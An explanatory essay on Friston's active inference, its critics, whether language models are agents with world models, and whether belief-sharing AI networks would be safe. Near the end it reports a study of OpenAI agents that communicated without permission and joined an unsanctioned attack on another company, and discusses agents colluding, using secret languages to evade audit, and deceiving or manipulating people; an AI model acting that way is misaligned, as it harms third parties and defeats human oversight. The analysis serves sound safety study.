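# Karl Friston on active inference as a foundation for safe, agentic AI

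## Who Karl Friston is and how active inference works

Active inference is a theory of how living things perceive, learn and act, and a method of building artificial intelligence. According to the theory, an animal carries a statistical model of its world, and everything it does, from moving its eyes to looking for food, helps keep that model and the world in agreement. The theory's main author is Karl Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London. He argues that machines built on the same principles would be real agents, which he thinks today's language models are not, and that people could live with them more safely.

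Friston, born in York in 1959, qualified in medicine, trained in psychiatry and became known for his work in brain imaging. His statistical parametric mapping, which became a standard way to analyse brain scans, tests whether a stimulus or task changed the signal at each point in the scan. His dynamic causal modelling, from 2003, estimates how brain regions influence one another. *Five Fristonian Formulae* (Parr, Pezzulo and colleagues, 2025), a birthday tribute from collaborators, traces one idea from these tools to his later work. In imaging, the scientist models how hidden causes produce the data, then assesses how well the data support the model. Under the free energy principle, the brain does the same. Friston extends the principle beyond brains, claiming that anything that keeps itself distinct from its surroundings can be described as if it were inferring the causes of what it senses.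 He was also chief scientist of VERSES AI, a company that tried to build AI on active inference, until he resigned in June 2026. The company's AI work has now ended.

Friston argues that language models, which first learn to predict text, lack agency and a model of the world grounded in acting on it. In his view, active inference supplies both, because an agent built on it chooses its actions for what they will reveal and bring about. He adds that such agents can share beliefs with people, which offers a way to align them, that is, to make their aims and conduct fit what people want or value. *Designing Ecosystems of Intelligence from First Principles* (Friston, Ramstead and colleagues, 2024), a white paper first posted in December 2022, is the longest statement of the programme. All twenty authors gave VERSES as an affiliation.

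### The model, the boundary and the evidence

A generative model is a probability model of how hidden states of the world, and the agent's own actions, produce what the agent observes. *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a person who knocks on a watermelon to find out whether it is ripe. Ripeness is the hidden state and the sound is the observation. The model consists of how common ripe melons are (the prior) and how ripe and unripe ones tend to sound (the likelihood), and the person uses it to infer from the sound how likely the melon is to be ripe. In active inference, the resulting probabilities are called beliefs, though the term doesn't imply that anyone consciously holds them.

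An agent also needs a Markov blanket, the statistical boundary that separates its internal states from the world outside. The blanket consists of sensory states, through which the world affects the internal states, and active states, through which the internal states affect the world. Once the state of the blanket is known, the outside world gives no further information about the internal states. *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle* (Friston, Da Costa and Parr, 2020) gives the example of a bacterium, in which the cell membrane supplies the sensory states and the protein filaments beneath it supply the active states.

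Things with such a boundary last only if they stay within a narrow range of states, as a fish must stay in water. Friston reads this as gathering evidence. A fish amounts to a model on which being wet is very probable, so by staying in the water it keeps producing the observations that the model predicts. This is self-evidencing, which means acting and learning to gather evidence for one's own generative model, and so for one's own continued existence.

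Model evidence is the probability that the agent's model gives to what the agent observes. The agent can raise it in three ways. It can revise its beliefs about the present state of things to fit the data, which is perception. It can revise the model itself, such as its idea of how ripe melons sound, which is learning; the white paper describes learning as slow inference. Or it can act so that the next data fit the model.

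### The two free energies

To compute model evidence exactly, one must add up the contributions of every possible hidden state, and in any realistic problem there are too many. The agent therefore works with variational free energy, a computable upper bound on surprise (surprise being the negative logarithm of model evidence). It equals complexity minus accuracy:

F = D[Q(s) ‖ P(s)] − E[ln P(o | s)]

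Here o is the observation, s is the hidden state, P is the generative model and Q is the agent's current beliefs. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is never negative, and it is zero when the two match. E is the average under Q. Complexity is how far the beliefs have moved from the prior, and accuracy is how well they account for the observation.

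Suppose half of all melons are ripe, and that a ripe one sounds resonant 80% of the time and an unripe one 20%. A shopper hears a melon make a resonant sound. If the shopper stays at even odds, that belief has zero complexity but explains the sound poorly, so its free energy is 0.92. Certainty that the melon is ripe explains the sound well but has high complexity, so its free energy is also 0.92. The belief that Bayes' rule prescribes, 80% ripe, lowers free energy to 0.69. This is the lowest value any belief can reach, and it equals the surprise of hearing a resonant sound.

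None of this was new with Friston. Statisticians and machine-learning researchers had used variational free energy for approximate inference since the 1990s. He applied it to action, and there a difficulty arises, because variational free energy needs an observation and a plan concerns observations that nobody has made yet. For planning, the agent uses expected free energy, the score of a possible course of action. Friston, Salvatori and colleagues (2023), in *Active Inference and Intentional Behaviour*, write it first as risk plus ambiguity:

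G(u) = D[Q(o | u) ‖ P(o | c)] − E[ln Q(o | s, u)]

The letter u stands for the course of action, and P(o | c) for the agent's prior preferences, the outcomes it expects for the kind of thing it is. These do the work that goals or rewards do elsewhere. Risk is the distance between the outcomes the agent predicts and the ones it prefers. Ambiguity is how unclear the observations would be even to someone who knew the true state. The same score is also minus expected information gain minus expected log preference:

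G(u) = −E[D[Q(s | o, u) ‖ Q(s | u)]] − E[ln P(o | c)]

Lower values are better in both forms. The two are equivalent because the information an observation carries about the state equals the spread of the predicted observations minus the spread that would remain if the state were known. A fuller version adds a term for what the agent would learn about the model's parameters.

An agent is in a dark room with an object that is equally likely to be on the left or the right. It can switch on the light and see where the object is, or leave the light off and see only darkness. If it prefers all three possible observations equally, preferences don't affect the comparison. With the light off, it learns nothing and scores 0. With the light on, it learns the object's location, a gain of ln 2, or about 0.69 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms). This gives a lower score of −0.69, so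 the agent switches on the light. Adding risk and ambiguity gives the same difference between the two options. With a preference of one third for each observation, risk is 1.10 in the dark and 0.41 in the light, and ambiguity is zero in both.

Suppose the agent now prefers darkness to either lit scene by 1 nat, so that its prior preferences make darkness about 2.7 times as probable as each of them. Compared with staying in the dark, turning on the light adds 1 to the score for the less preferred scene and subtracts 0.69 for the information gained. The light therefore scores 0.31 and darkness scores 0. Because lower is better, the agent leaves the light off and never finds the object. Small choices in the set-up also matter. If the agent expects darkness half the time and each lit scene a quarter of the time, the two actions tie exactly, although most people would call that agent indifferent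 between light and dark.

Because the formula already includes curiosity, engineers don't have to add a bonus for exploring. Whether the agent acts on its curiosity depends on its preferences. Friston and colleagues note that designers usually write these in by hand, though an agent can learn them in some kinds of problem.

### Preferences in place of reward

Reinforcement learning is the more familiar way to build an AI that acts. A designer specifies a numerical reward, and the system learns to collect as much of it as it can over time. In the white paper, Friston and his co-authors treat the Bayesian form of reinforcement learning as a special case of active inference, in which the agent has a very precise preference about one outcome, called reward, and very vague preferences about all others. In the general case, the agent has many preferences of different strengths and looks for behaviour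 that satisfies them together. Their examples are a firm preference against being eaten and a mild one for coffee over tea in the morning.

Friston and colleagues base their case for doing without reward partly on an experiment published in 2022, in which cultured neurons wired to a simulated game of Pong learned to return the ball. They point out that nobody knows what such a culture finds rewarding, so the experimenters could not have trained it with rewards. Instead, the experimenters sent it unpredictable noise whenever the paddle missed, on the theory that a self-evidencing network avoids surprise. A sceptic may reply that noise after every miss looks much like a penalty.

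The simulations in the same paper bear more directly on engineering. An agent that began with no knowledge of the game learned to play fluently on a board of 5 by 6 squares by avoiding states it had found unpredictable. On a harder board, 8 by 4, it struggled. The researchers then gave it a set of intended states, those in which the paddle meets the ball, and had it reason backwards from them to rule out moves that would not lead there. It mastered the harder game in under three minutes of simulated time. As in reinforcement learning, then, designers still have to specify correctly what the machine should pursue, here by choosing its preferences and intended states.

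### Is the free energy principle sound?

Critics ask what evidence could count against a principle that covers nearly everything. In *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes calls it "an unfalsifiable tautology" and says its proponents accept this. Friston agreed in a 2018 interview that nobody could disprove it, and compared it with Hamilton's principle of stationary action, from which physicists derive equations of motion. Experiments can test only specific hypotheses about how a brain might conform to the principle, such as predictive coding, the idea that the brain corrects its predictions by passing their errors upwards.

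Andrews (2021), in *The math is not the territory*, goes further and defends the principle's emptiness. On this account the principle is a mathematical structure without content, so asking whether it is true is a category mistake. For example, Alfred Lotka proposed a set of equations for chemical reactions in 1910, and Vito Volterra used equations of the same form in 1926 for predators and prey in the Adriatic. Only Volterra's interpretation of the equations as a description of fish could be true or false. Andrews thinks that Friston's own descriptions, which are often too literal, encourage people to mistake the mathematics for a discovery about nature.

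The comparison with mechanics is weaker than it looks, because Hamilton's principle applies to conservative systems, whose total energy stays constant, while organisms continually lose energy to their surroundings. Radomski and Dołęga (2024) argue in *Forced Friends* that if the two principles are equivalent, Friston's does not apply to living things, and if it does apply to them, the two are only analogous. An analogy is enough for his point about what experiments can test, but it does not give his principle the status of a law of physics.

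In *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020) showed that the literature had conflated two definitions of a Markov blanket. The first requires that inside and outside do not act on each other directly, and the second that they are statistically independent once the blanket is known. The critics constructed systems that satisfy each definition without the other, and gave a counterexample to the original lemma used to justify describing systems as performing inference. Friston and colleagues replied that some of these observations were correct but that "none confound" the principle, which applies only where both conditions hold. They conceded that early versions had not said this.

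Later criticism came from researchers closer to Friston. Aguilera, Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley, the last three of whom also signed the white paper, argued that the principle as usually written is uninformative about the dynamics of many physical systems. In *Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle*, Sakthivadivel (2022) judged their derivations largely correct on two points and conjectured that a version about paths through states, rather than the states themselves, would still hold. The doctoral thesis *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience* (2024), by a mathematician who had worked with Friston, says that when that work began the principle was "a physicist's intuition" that still lacked rigorous foundations. By these accounts, people were drawing large conclusions from the mathematics before it was finished.

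Some of those conclusions concern where an organism or a mind ends. Bruineberg and colleagues distinguish "Pearl blankets", named after the computer scientist Judea Pearl, which are parts of a model that help someone reason with it, from "Friston blankets", which are supposed to be physical boundaries between agents and their environments. Even when the mathematics works, getting from the first to the second requires further philosophical premises. Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, accept this warning but see a continuum between the two interpretations where Bruineberg and colleagues see a sharp distinction.

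In *On the Map-Territory Fallacy Fallacy*, Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston (2022) deny that there is any confusion between map and territory. They write that the free energy principle maps "that part of the territory that behaves as if it were a map". On their view, scientists can legitimately speak of models inside a system because the system they are modelling itself tracks its surroundings. This works for their thin sense of "model", in which anything that can be described as estimating a quantity represents it, and they allow that most things qualify. But the argument falls far short of showing that a given Markov blanket marks the edge of an agent in any sense that separates agents from other objects.

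Much of this dispute is irrelevant to engineers. Biehl and colleagues say that the flaws they found do not affect work that assumes an agent minimises expected free energy. People build such agents on that assumption, by writing down a generative model and some preferences and then running the computation. Friston and colleagues themselves call the principle on its own "just a theoretical exercise". One defender, in *A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle*, expects active inference to fail as a general theory of agency but remain useful, as Newtonian mechanics has.

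Conversely, even if the free energy principle were true without exception, it would not follow that AI built on active inference works better or is safer than other AI. In the white paper, Friston and his co-authors extend their account of existence as modelling to everything "from rocks to rockstars", and they cite a proof that all canonical neural networks already minimise their free energy. A principle that broad also covers reinforcement learners and language models, so it gives no reason to build one kind of AI rather than another.

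## Do language models have agency and a model of the world?

If language models minimise free energy just as organisms do, the difference between them must lie in what their generative models contain. Friston thinks an animal's model includes the consequences of the actions it could take while a language model's does not, which is why he calls only the animal an agent.

### Friston's definition of an agent

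In an interview for VERSES's *Karl's Corner* (2025), Friston defined an agent as something that can choose between actions according to the outcomes and information they will bring. To compare its possible actions, an agent needs a generative model that includes their consequences. In a later interview, Friston and Sobrado's *If I Exist, I Have Adapted* (2026), he called this a minimal sense of agency and described a further level, where the model also includes the hypothesis that "it is me that is acting". For example, two people carrying a table need that hypothesis to work out whose step made it tilt.

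Friston and colleagues distinguish three grades of behaviour in their paper on intentional behaviour, which appeared in *Neural Computation* in 2025. Reactive behaviour responds to stimuli without anticipating what will follow, as a thermostat does. Sentient behaviour involves planning on the basis of the sensory consequences of actions, and insects might show it. Intentional behaviour aims at a particular end state that may be many steps away, and mammals might show that. (The word "sentient" implies nothing about consciousness: in the white paper it means only responsive to sensory impressions.) The two higher grades differ in how the agent chooses a course of action u:

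Sentient: P(u) = σ(−G(u))

Intentional: P(u) = σ(−G(u) − H(u))

G is expected free energy, and σ turns the scores into probabilities so that the agent favours low scores. H comes from the backward reasoning the agent used in the harder game of Pong and penalises actions that make no progress towards the intended state.

The researchers compared the two on a version of the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, with four balls on three towers and 360 possible arrangements. Both agents knew the legal moves and looked only one move ahead. The agent that merely preferred outcomes resembling the target solved problems of up to four moves and failed on longer ones. The agent with the target arrangement as its intended state solved all 100 problems. Friston and colleagues add that the method suits only cases where the goal is precise and the agent already knows the effects of its actions.

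They class the simplest reinforcement learning, which stores the best action for each situation, as reactive. They also claim that reinforcement learning cannot explain the two higher grades. This claim is too strong, because they acknowledge elsewhere that some reinforcement learners simulate possible futures before choosing actions.

A bare language model, which takes in text and gives probabilities for the next word or part of a word, looks reactive on this scale. It is harder to place a system that drafts a plan, tries it, reads the result and revises the plan. Friston and colleagues called neurons in a dish sentient because their play could be described as planning. If behaviour is enough for the neurons, it seems it should be enough for software too.

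### Do they choose what they learn from?

In *Generating meaning*, Pezzulo, Parr and colleagues, including Friston (2024), argue that language models are passive. They write that organisms continually test their best models by intervening in the world, and that this testing is essential to genuine understanding. A language model, by contrast, starts by learning from text that other people wrote and its developers selected. In *Shared worlds, shared minds*, Pezzulo, Parr and Friston (2025) again argue that these models are passive, because they cannot choose what to attend to, read or ignore, and cannot direct their own learning. Friston set a stricter test in the *Karl's Corner* interview, saying that to be an agent, a language model would have to choose whom to listen to and issue the prompts itself.

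Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023), in *Predictive Minds*, reply that passivity is a matter of degree. In the terms of active inference, a language model's outputs are active states, because they change the world. People carry out plans that a chatbot wrote, other software uses its answers, and its text ends up on web pages, some of which enter the training data of later models. Language models are therefore atypical active inference agents, whose loop from action back to perception is loose and slow. In AXRP's *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit* (2024), Kulveit, who leads a research group on AI alignment, said that when he moves his hand, what he sees changes at once, whereas almost nothing a language model did in use came back quickly for it to learn from.

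In their 2023 paper, Kulveit and colleagues listed ways the loop might tighten. Developers could train new models on text that older ones had published or on records of conversations with users, or update a model continuously as it worked. They expected commercial pressure to push developers in this direction. They also predicted that a tighter loop would make models more aware of themselves, and that such models would start to change the world to fit their predictions without anyone intending it.

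Since then, developers have also begun training language models by having them act. In a typical exercise, the model writes a program, runs it, reads the error messages and tries again, and the training strengthens whatever led to a working program. What the model learns from therefore depends on what it did. Systems trained this way often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They choose which files to open and what to search for, so after the first instruction they in effect issue most of their own prompts.

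A narrower version of the criticism still holds. Language models get much of their knowledge from text they had no part in choosing. In most systems now in use, what an agent learns during a task goes into its working notes, and the underlying model doesn't change unless developers later train on the record. So although agents can now perceive the results of their actions, lasting learning from those results is still slow.

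The word "passive" may overstate how much this matters. Pezzulo, Parr and Friston acknowledge that an agent may not need to take an active part in learning if its data are varied enough to cover every relevant contingency. They worry that a system confined to human data cannot go beyond what humans know and express, but this objection does not apply to a model that also learns from the results of its own attempts.

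### Do they have goals of their own?

Pezzulo, Parr and Friston state that language models have no intentions. An animal feels hunger or cold and learns from such signals what matters to it, so its model of the world is from the start a model of what is good or bad for it. A language model's training has no equivalent of these signals.

Philosophers outside the active inference camp have reached similar conclusions. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, set three conditions for autonomous agency, drawn from theories that tie the mind to the body. An agent must be a product of its own activity, generate its own norms or goals, and start and sustain its interactions with its environment. They conclude that language models fail the first two conditions and partly fail the third. Shea (2026), in *AI systems do not (yet) have purposes of their own*, accepts that AI agents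 have purposes, unlike rocks and glaciers, but argues that people impose those purposes on them. He thinks this is true even when an AI system starts to pursue goals that conflict with what people want. He does not think that only living things could have purposes of their own, and he sees "tiny hints" of AI systems heading that way.

The same standard rules out the agents Friston has built. The researchers told the puzzle-solving agent which arrangement of balls to aim for, so nobody would say it wanted that arrangement. Active inference also doesn't produce goals by itself. Kulveit pointed out on AXRP that a system driven only to reduce prediction error would explore a little and then try to make its surroundings more predictable. Animals do more because evolution fixed some of their expectations, such as a normal body temperature, so they can't just get used to being cold. They learn the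 rest. Someone who expects to be wearing a sweater outdoors in cold weather will pick one up on the way out, so the expectation works as a goal.

On this account, animals also get their most basic goals from elsewhere, but those goals serve their own survival. A program has no comparable stake in what it does, whether it runs on active inference or on a language model. *The Missing Reward* (2025) proposes putting a language model inside an active inference agent as its world model, and replacing the rewards that designers have to keep engineering with a drive to minimise free energy. If Kulveit is right, that drive alone would not be enough. *The Problem of Meaning* (2022) defends the idea that minimising expected free energy could be an artificial agent's own norm, but also considers the objection that such an agent might be only a model of autonomy, much as a model of a storm is not wet.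 On this objection, the agent might need a material body to have real autonomy.

A lack of purposes also may not be a defect. Shea sees it as an opportunity to build ever more powerful tools while purposes continue to come only from living things.

### Do they have a model of the world, and is it grounded?

On grounding, Friston argues that an organism learns its model by acting and predicting what it will then sense, which ties the model to a body and a place. Text provides no such tie. In the 2025 paper, Pezzulo, Parr and Friston ask whether an AI that has learned from a carpentry book could build a chair, whether language models form explicit models of the outside world or only appear to, and whether more data and more senses would make up for whatever they lack. They leave these questions open. *Generating meaning* had stated more confidently that passive learning misses something essential.

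A language model could have a model of the world without having acquired it through a body. The psychologist Elan Barenholtz, in *LLMs show that perception doesn’t reveal reality*, argues that a language model stores no facts and no picture of the world, and only produces one word after another. He thinks the brain works in a similar way, so his argument, if correct, would also refute active inference.

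Experiments are evidence against the flat denial that language models have a model of the world. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small network of the same type as GPT on sequences of moves in the board game Othello, without showing it the board or the rules. They could still read the position of the pieces from the network's internal activity, and when they changed that activity to represent a different position, the network predicted moves that were legal in that position. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that any agent that can fully observe its environment and reach a wide enough range of goals over many steps must have learned a predictive model of that environment. They also proved that one can recover this model from the agent's choices. The theorem does not cover agents that optimize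 only for the immediate result.

Such models can still be shallow. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a network on the orbits of simulated planets until it predicted their paths well. When they trained it further to predict the forces on the planets, its predictions did not follow Newton's law of gravitation and implied different wrong laws for different samples. The network had learned to extend orbits without learning what produces them. Friston's complaint is much closer to this than to the claim that language models contain no world model, and experiments can settle it case by case.

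Supporters of active inference have little reason to think a language model would learn nothing about the world. As Kulveit and colleagues observe, under the theory a learner with enough capacity can learn rich representations of the world just by reducing prediction error. Text reflects the world, so a system that predicts text well should come to represent much of what the text is about.

Kulveit and colleagues do think that the way language models learn affects how they treat fact and fiction. They ask the reader to imagine perceiving nothing except overheard conversations, which switch every few minutes to different speakers in a different year. When someone draws a sword and shouts about heretics, the listener cannot tell whether this is history, a fantasy tale or a video game. Invented worlds would seem as real as the actual one to a mind that learned this way. They therefore expect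 language models to state falsehoods as fact, and suggest that training documents with a more stable context would help.

Pezzulo, Parr and Friston suggest that training models on vision, sound and the position of a robot's body could also give them a better-grounded notion of force or temperature. If so, grounding comes in degrees, and a language model connected to a robot is better grounded than a chatbot.

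### Do they know what they don't know, and do they try to find out?

Friston's last criticism concerns uncertainty. He said in the VERSES interview that an efficient system has to quantify, represent and store what it does not know, and then act to resolve it. Language models assign a probability to every possible next word, but these probabilities are about wording. Asked for the capital of Australia, a model might give equal probability to beginning with "Canberra" and beginning with "The capital", even though it would name Canberra either way.

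AA-Omniscience, a test by the firm Artificial Analysis, comes closer to what he means. It measures how often a model guesses when it does not know a fact. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...*, Artificial Analysis (November 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, at maximum effort, guessed on 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly. In *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...*, Artificial Analysis (October 2026) gave figures of 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. The rates vary so widely that confident guessing cannot be unavoidable for language models. However, the measure leaves out the questions a model gets right, so a model that declined to answer anything would score 0%. A low rate shows restraint, but other measures are needed to show that a model declines on the right questions.

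*ARC-AGI-3*, which François Chollet and the ARC Prize Foundation introduced in March 2026, is another test of whether language models act to reduce their uncertainty. It consists of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the goal, build a model of how the game responds and plan a series of moves. In *Measuring AGI*, Greg Kamradt (2025) explained that the point was to compare how efficiently people and machines learn new rules. The test is fair by Friston's own standards. In the VERSES interview, he spoke warmly of a conversation with the engineer behind the ARC challenge and thought the two sides were looking for the same next step in AI.

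At first the results favoured him. Humans could solve every game, while frontier models scored under 1%. That summer the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk (MLST), in *The Benchmark With No Instructions* (2026), interviewed a team with a leading entry. According to the MLST notes, the score depends on both whether a system wins and how few actions it needs, and agents tended to fix on a wrong goal and never recover. Scores then rose sharply. Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, quoted ARC Prize's verified results for GPT-6.2 Astra, which were 100% with a test setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% on the standard one. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz (November 2026) put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 79% on the standard setup.

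The perfect score is partly due to the adapted setup. But even the standard results refute the claim that systems built on language models cannot explore, infer how an unfamiliar world works and plan in it. The exploring agent in the paper by Friston and colleagues faced a far easier problem. It explored a small maze for 256 steps, choosing the moves that would teach it the most, and then found its way to a target. The researchers had given it the possible locations and the five available moves, and they gave it the target when it had to go there.

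GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on the games, though only with the adapted setup, yet it guessed on well over half of the factual questions it could not answer correctly. An active inference agent decides what is worth exploring from how uncertain its beliefs are, so exploring well and recognising its own ignorance depend on the same information. Language models can evidently do the first well and the second badly, and a supporter of Friston could fairly say that his design would keep the two abilities linked.

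Neither test shows whether a machine has goals of its own, because a player that discovers what counts as winning and pursues it is still serving a purpose that the game's designers chose. The games are played on a screen, so they don't test bodily grounding either. Success in them amounts to understanding only if understanding requires nothing more than predicting and acting well in new situations. Friston and his co-authors think it requires more, so no game score would persuade them that a machine understands.

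Whether language models have agency and a model of the world may not matter for many uses. Pezzulo, Parr and Friston concede that if scaling up present methods produces a robot that can clean a house or help to care for someone, it may not matter how the robot learned or whether it understands. They doubt that such robots would cope with the noise and ambiguity of the real world, and suggest that people might have to simplify homes, factories and roads to suit the robots. Friston also doubts that scaling up is efficient. In an interview for Singularity's *How Free Energy Shapes the Future of AI*, he called the pursuit of more data and more parameters "exactly the wrong direction", and said that a well-designed system would look for the least data that resolves its uncertainty. A language model can be inefficient in this way and still be an agent in every sense discussed here.

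## Would AI systems that share beliefs with people be aligned with them?

Instead of ever larger models, Friston proposes a network of many different ones. In the white paper, he and his colleagues expect the most capable AI to consist of people, robots, sensors and software, each with knowledge of its own part of the world. They point to schools of fish, which can follow changes in light across a wide stretch of water even though each fish senses only the brightness where it is. What they call shared intelligence would arise in a similar way among agents that share parts of their generative models. They hope that machines that share beliefs with people will also come to share their aims.

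### How agents would pool what they know

Friston and colleagues give the example of someone alone in a large dark room who feels a tail, then several legs, then a trunk, and concludes that there is an elephant in the room. If five friends stand elsewhere in the room and everyone calls out what they feel, the group reaches that conclusion much sooner. To pool their observations, all six people need the same idea of a trunk and a common word for it. Each must also separate what depends on where they are standing from what is true of the room. Otherwise, a report of a leg and a report of a tail will look like a disagreement.

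The white paper proposes using factor graphs to build this into machines. A generative model of many things is too large to handle whole, so engineers break it into factors, smaller probability distributions that multiply together to give the full one. A model of an object might have one factor for what it is and another for where it is, since what an object is has little bearing on where it is. In a factor graph, these factors are the nodes, and the messages that pass between them summarise what each implies for its neighbours. Friston and colleagues imagine one vast graph made up of a smaller graph for each agent. Messages within an agent's graph update its beliefs. Agents communicate through messages between their graphs, which can be about any factor they both contain. For example, a delivery drone and a shopkeeper's phone might share little besides a factor for whether the street is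 clear.

A message has to carry probabilities, so the receiver knows how sure the sender is. It also has to identify the factor it concerns and where it came from. No agent could attend to every message, so each would choose the ones it expects to learn most from. Friston and colleagues consider this choice a solved problem in the simple case where agents care only about information. They add in a footnote that agents who prefer certain partners can form echo chambers. In *Small steps for mankind* (2023), Kastel, Hesp, Friston and colleagues simulated 50 agents who could choose whom to talk to. The agents split into groups that sustained their own beliefs.

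Messages with addresses need a common format, and the white paper looked to the Spatial Web for one. A working group of the engineers' association IEEE was drafting this standard under the number P2874. The association's board approved it on 28 May 2025, and it is now active as IEEE 2874-2025. According to IEEE (2025), its content is identical to a document that the Spatial Web Foundation supplied, and the working group's chair is Gabriel René, one of the white paper's authors. The standard covers how to request data about things in a given area, how to describe objects and activities, and how to check who may read or change the data. It also includes a language for contracts that both people and machines can read. VERSES claims in *Spatial Web Standards Approval* that the standard makes software agents explainable and governable. The standard could help people enforce permissions, but an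 agent with valid credentials can still have the wrong goals.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose two agents are undecided about a hypothesis, and each then finds independent evidence that favours it 4 to 1, which makes each 80% sure. If they share their evidence, they can correctly multiply the odds because the evidence is independent, and both reach 16 to 1, or 94%. But if each then announces this conclusion and treats the other's announcement as fresh evidence of 16 to 1, both move to 256 to 1, or 99.6%, even though neither has learned anything new.

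In *Belief sharing* (2024), Çatal, Van de Maele and colleagues, all at VERSES, found that simulated agents make this mistake when they exchange their conclusions. They proposed that agents exchange only likelihoods, which measure how strongly each new observation favours each possibility. In the example, each agent would send "4 to 1" once, and both would stop at 94%. The requirement that each message include its origin would help, because a receiver could recognise a report it had already counted.

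People are harder to fit into this scheme because they mostly report conclusions and can't easily separate what they have just seen from what they already thought. They may also hold beliefs for reasons unrelated to evidence. According to *On the Variational Costs of Changing Our Minds* (2025), beliefs often mark group membership, so changing one can look disloyal, and people overestimate how severely others will punish them for it. A thousand people who repeat their group's view may together have no more evidence than one person. Copies of an AI model that learned from the same data would have much the same problem.

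### Do shared beliefs make machines safe?

Pooling beliefs, even perfectly, would only make the agents' beliefs more accurate. The case for safety also depends on other premises, including that people could inspect the machines. Friston and colleagues describe most current AI systems as black boxes. An active inference agent has explicit beliefs about definite states, so an auditor could query those beliefs or work out afterwards why the agent acted as it did.

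People can read the beliefs of a small model, but a joint belief about only 20 yes-or-no questions can require more than a million probabilities. A factor graph needs fewer when the questions are largely independent, but someone still has to know what each factor means, which is difficult if the agent learned it. In *A Framework for Inherently Safer AGI through Language-Mediated Active Inference* (2025), Wen, a researcher at IBM, is sympathetic to the approach but argues that in complex environments the usual tables of preferences are no easier to interpret than the weights of a neural network. Wen proposes having a language model express the beliefs and preferences in ordinary sentences. People could then read them, but an auditor would also have to establish that the sentences determine what the system does.

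The forum essay *Properties of current AIs and some predictions of the evolution of AI* gives the best reply on auditing. It argues that if an agent's success in the network depends only on explicit beliefs, and the design makes hidden ones hard to maintain, agents have no incentive to develop a secret language. Since preferences are a kind of belief, their goals would be in the open too. Agents would collude only if the design was not a stable equilibrium, meaning some of them could gain by behaving differently. The essay leaves open whether anyone can build a stable design. It would be especially hard in a network connected to the real economy, where people will sometimes pay for secrecy.

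Friston has since acknowledged part of the problem. In August 2025, Pezzulo and colleagues, including Friston, wrote that systems which learn through their own activity give people fewer opportunities for oversight and might devise strategies nobody can understand. The same independence would make a machine an agent in Friston's sense.

Another premise is that an agent with many preferences to satisfy at once will not maximise one number at the expense of everything its designers left out of it, as people often fear AI will. A cleaning robot of this kind might prefer a clean floor, a quiet house and an unharmed cat, and it would gain little from a spotless floor if it hurt the cat. But the preferences protect only what somebody thought to include, and the agent still combines them into a single score, expected free energy. Da Costa, Gavenčiak, Friston and colleagues (2024) note in *Possible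 Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents* that one can interpret the logarithms of the preferred probabilities as rewards. The designer of a reinforcement learner can reward moderation too. Much therefore depends on who writes the preferences, and Friston and colleagues do not settle who would write them for a network of people who disagree.

They also expect the machines to understand people's point of view. They define sympathetic intelligence as the ability to share parts of a generative model with others, take their perspective and understand the world similarly enough to act together. Such an agent would be curious about its users and ask them what they want. However, Da Costa and colleagues concede that an agent could use this understanding to manipulate or deceive others, and that even a benevolent one might tell white lies. They propose making the agent act in line with others'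 preferences. This is sensible, but it means designers have to add goodwill, because understanding alone does not produce it.

### One battery, two robots

The claim that shared models give rise to shared goals is the most ambitious part of the argument. Two delivery robots may agree completely that only one charged battery is left, yet their goals conflict because each has the goal of taking it. Neither robot has a false belief to correct, and better communication would only help them discover the conflict sooner.

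A defender can reply that preferences are part of the generative model, so robots that shared the whole model would also share its preferences. Da Costa and colleagues cite simulations in which populations came to share one model and its preferences, but they add that this may happen only on an evolutionary timescale. Even then, robots with identical models would compete if each model contained the preference "I have the battery", because "I" refers to a different robot in each. To avoid this, the preference has to be about the world as a whole, for example that the robot with the more urgent delivery gets the battery.

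Friston and colleagues, however, propose that agents share only certain factors. They reject the ant colony as a pattern because most of its members are replaceable copies. They want a network of unique individuals with different experiences, and they say its design must safeguard people's individuality. This is sensible, since near-copies would tend to make the same mistakes. But if the members have less in common, there is less reason to expect them to want the same things.

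As a compromise, agents could share the factors that settle conflicts, such as who goes first, and differ in other respects. People who disagree about religion can still obey the same traffic laws. Safety would then depend on which factors the agents shared, and the white paper gives no method for choosing them. Contact between agents is certainly not enough to make them safe. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a study for the evaluation group METR, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents, none of them active inference agents, had communicated without permission and that about 700 had joined an unsanctioned attack on another company.

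### The white paper's own warnings

Friston and colleagues warn that agents can adapt to one another without being friendly, as predators and prey do, and that they can also reach equilibria in which a healthy diversity of perspectives disappears. Friston made a similar point about social media in the interview *Karl Friston — Functioning Brains and Psychotic Societies*. He said that dense connectivity "is death", because things remain distinct only while most of the possible links between them are missing. Yet the white paper predicts that super-intelligence will emerge from "dense interactions" between agents.

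Power is another concern. Friston and colleagues suggest that a network could monitor itself using a layered factor graph, in which higher levels can control which messages the lower ones attend to. They acknowledge that this raises the question of authority and that designers would have to guard against abuses of power. If people are among the nodes, whoever runs the upper layers can influence which messages everyone else receives.

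Friston and colleagues also acknowledge that a system that learns from discriminatory data will be biased whatever technology its makers use, though explicit models might help people find and measure the bias. They write that "narrowly technical means" cannot resolve such concerns. They expect society to need some combination of new social policies, government regulation and ethical norms, but don't propose particular laws.

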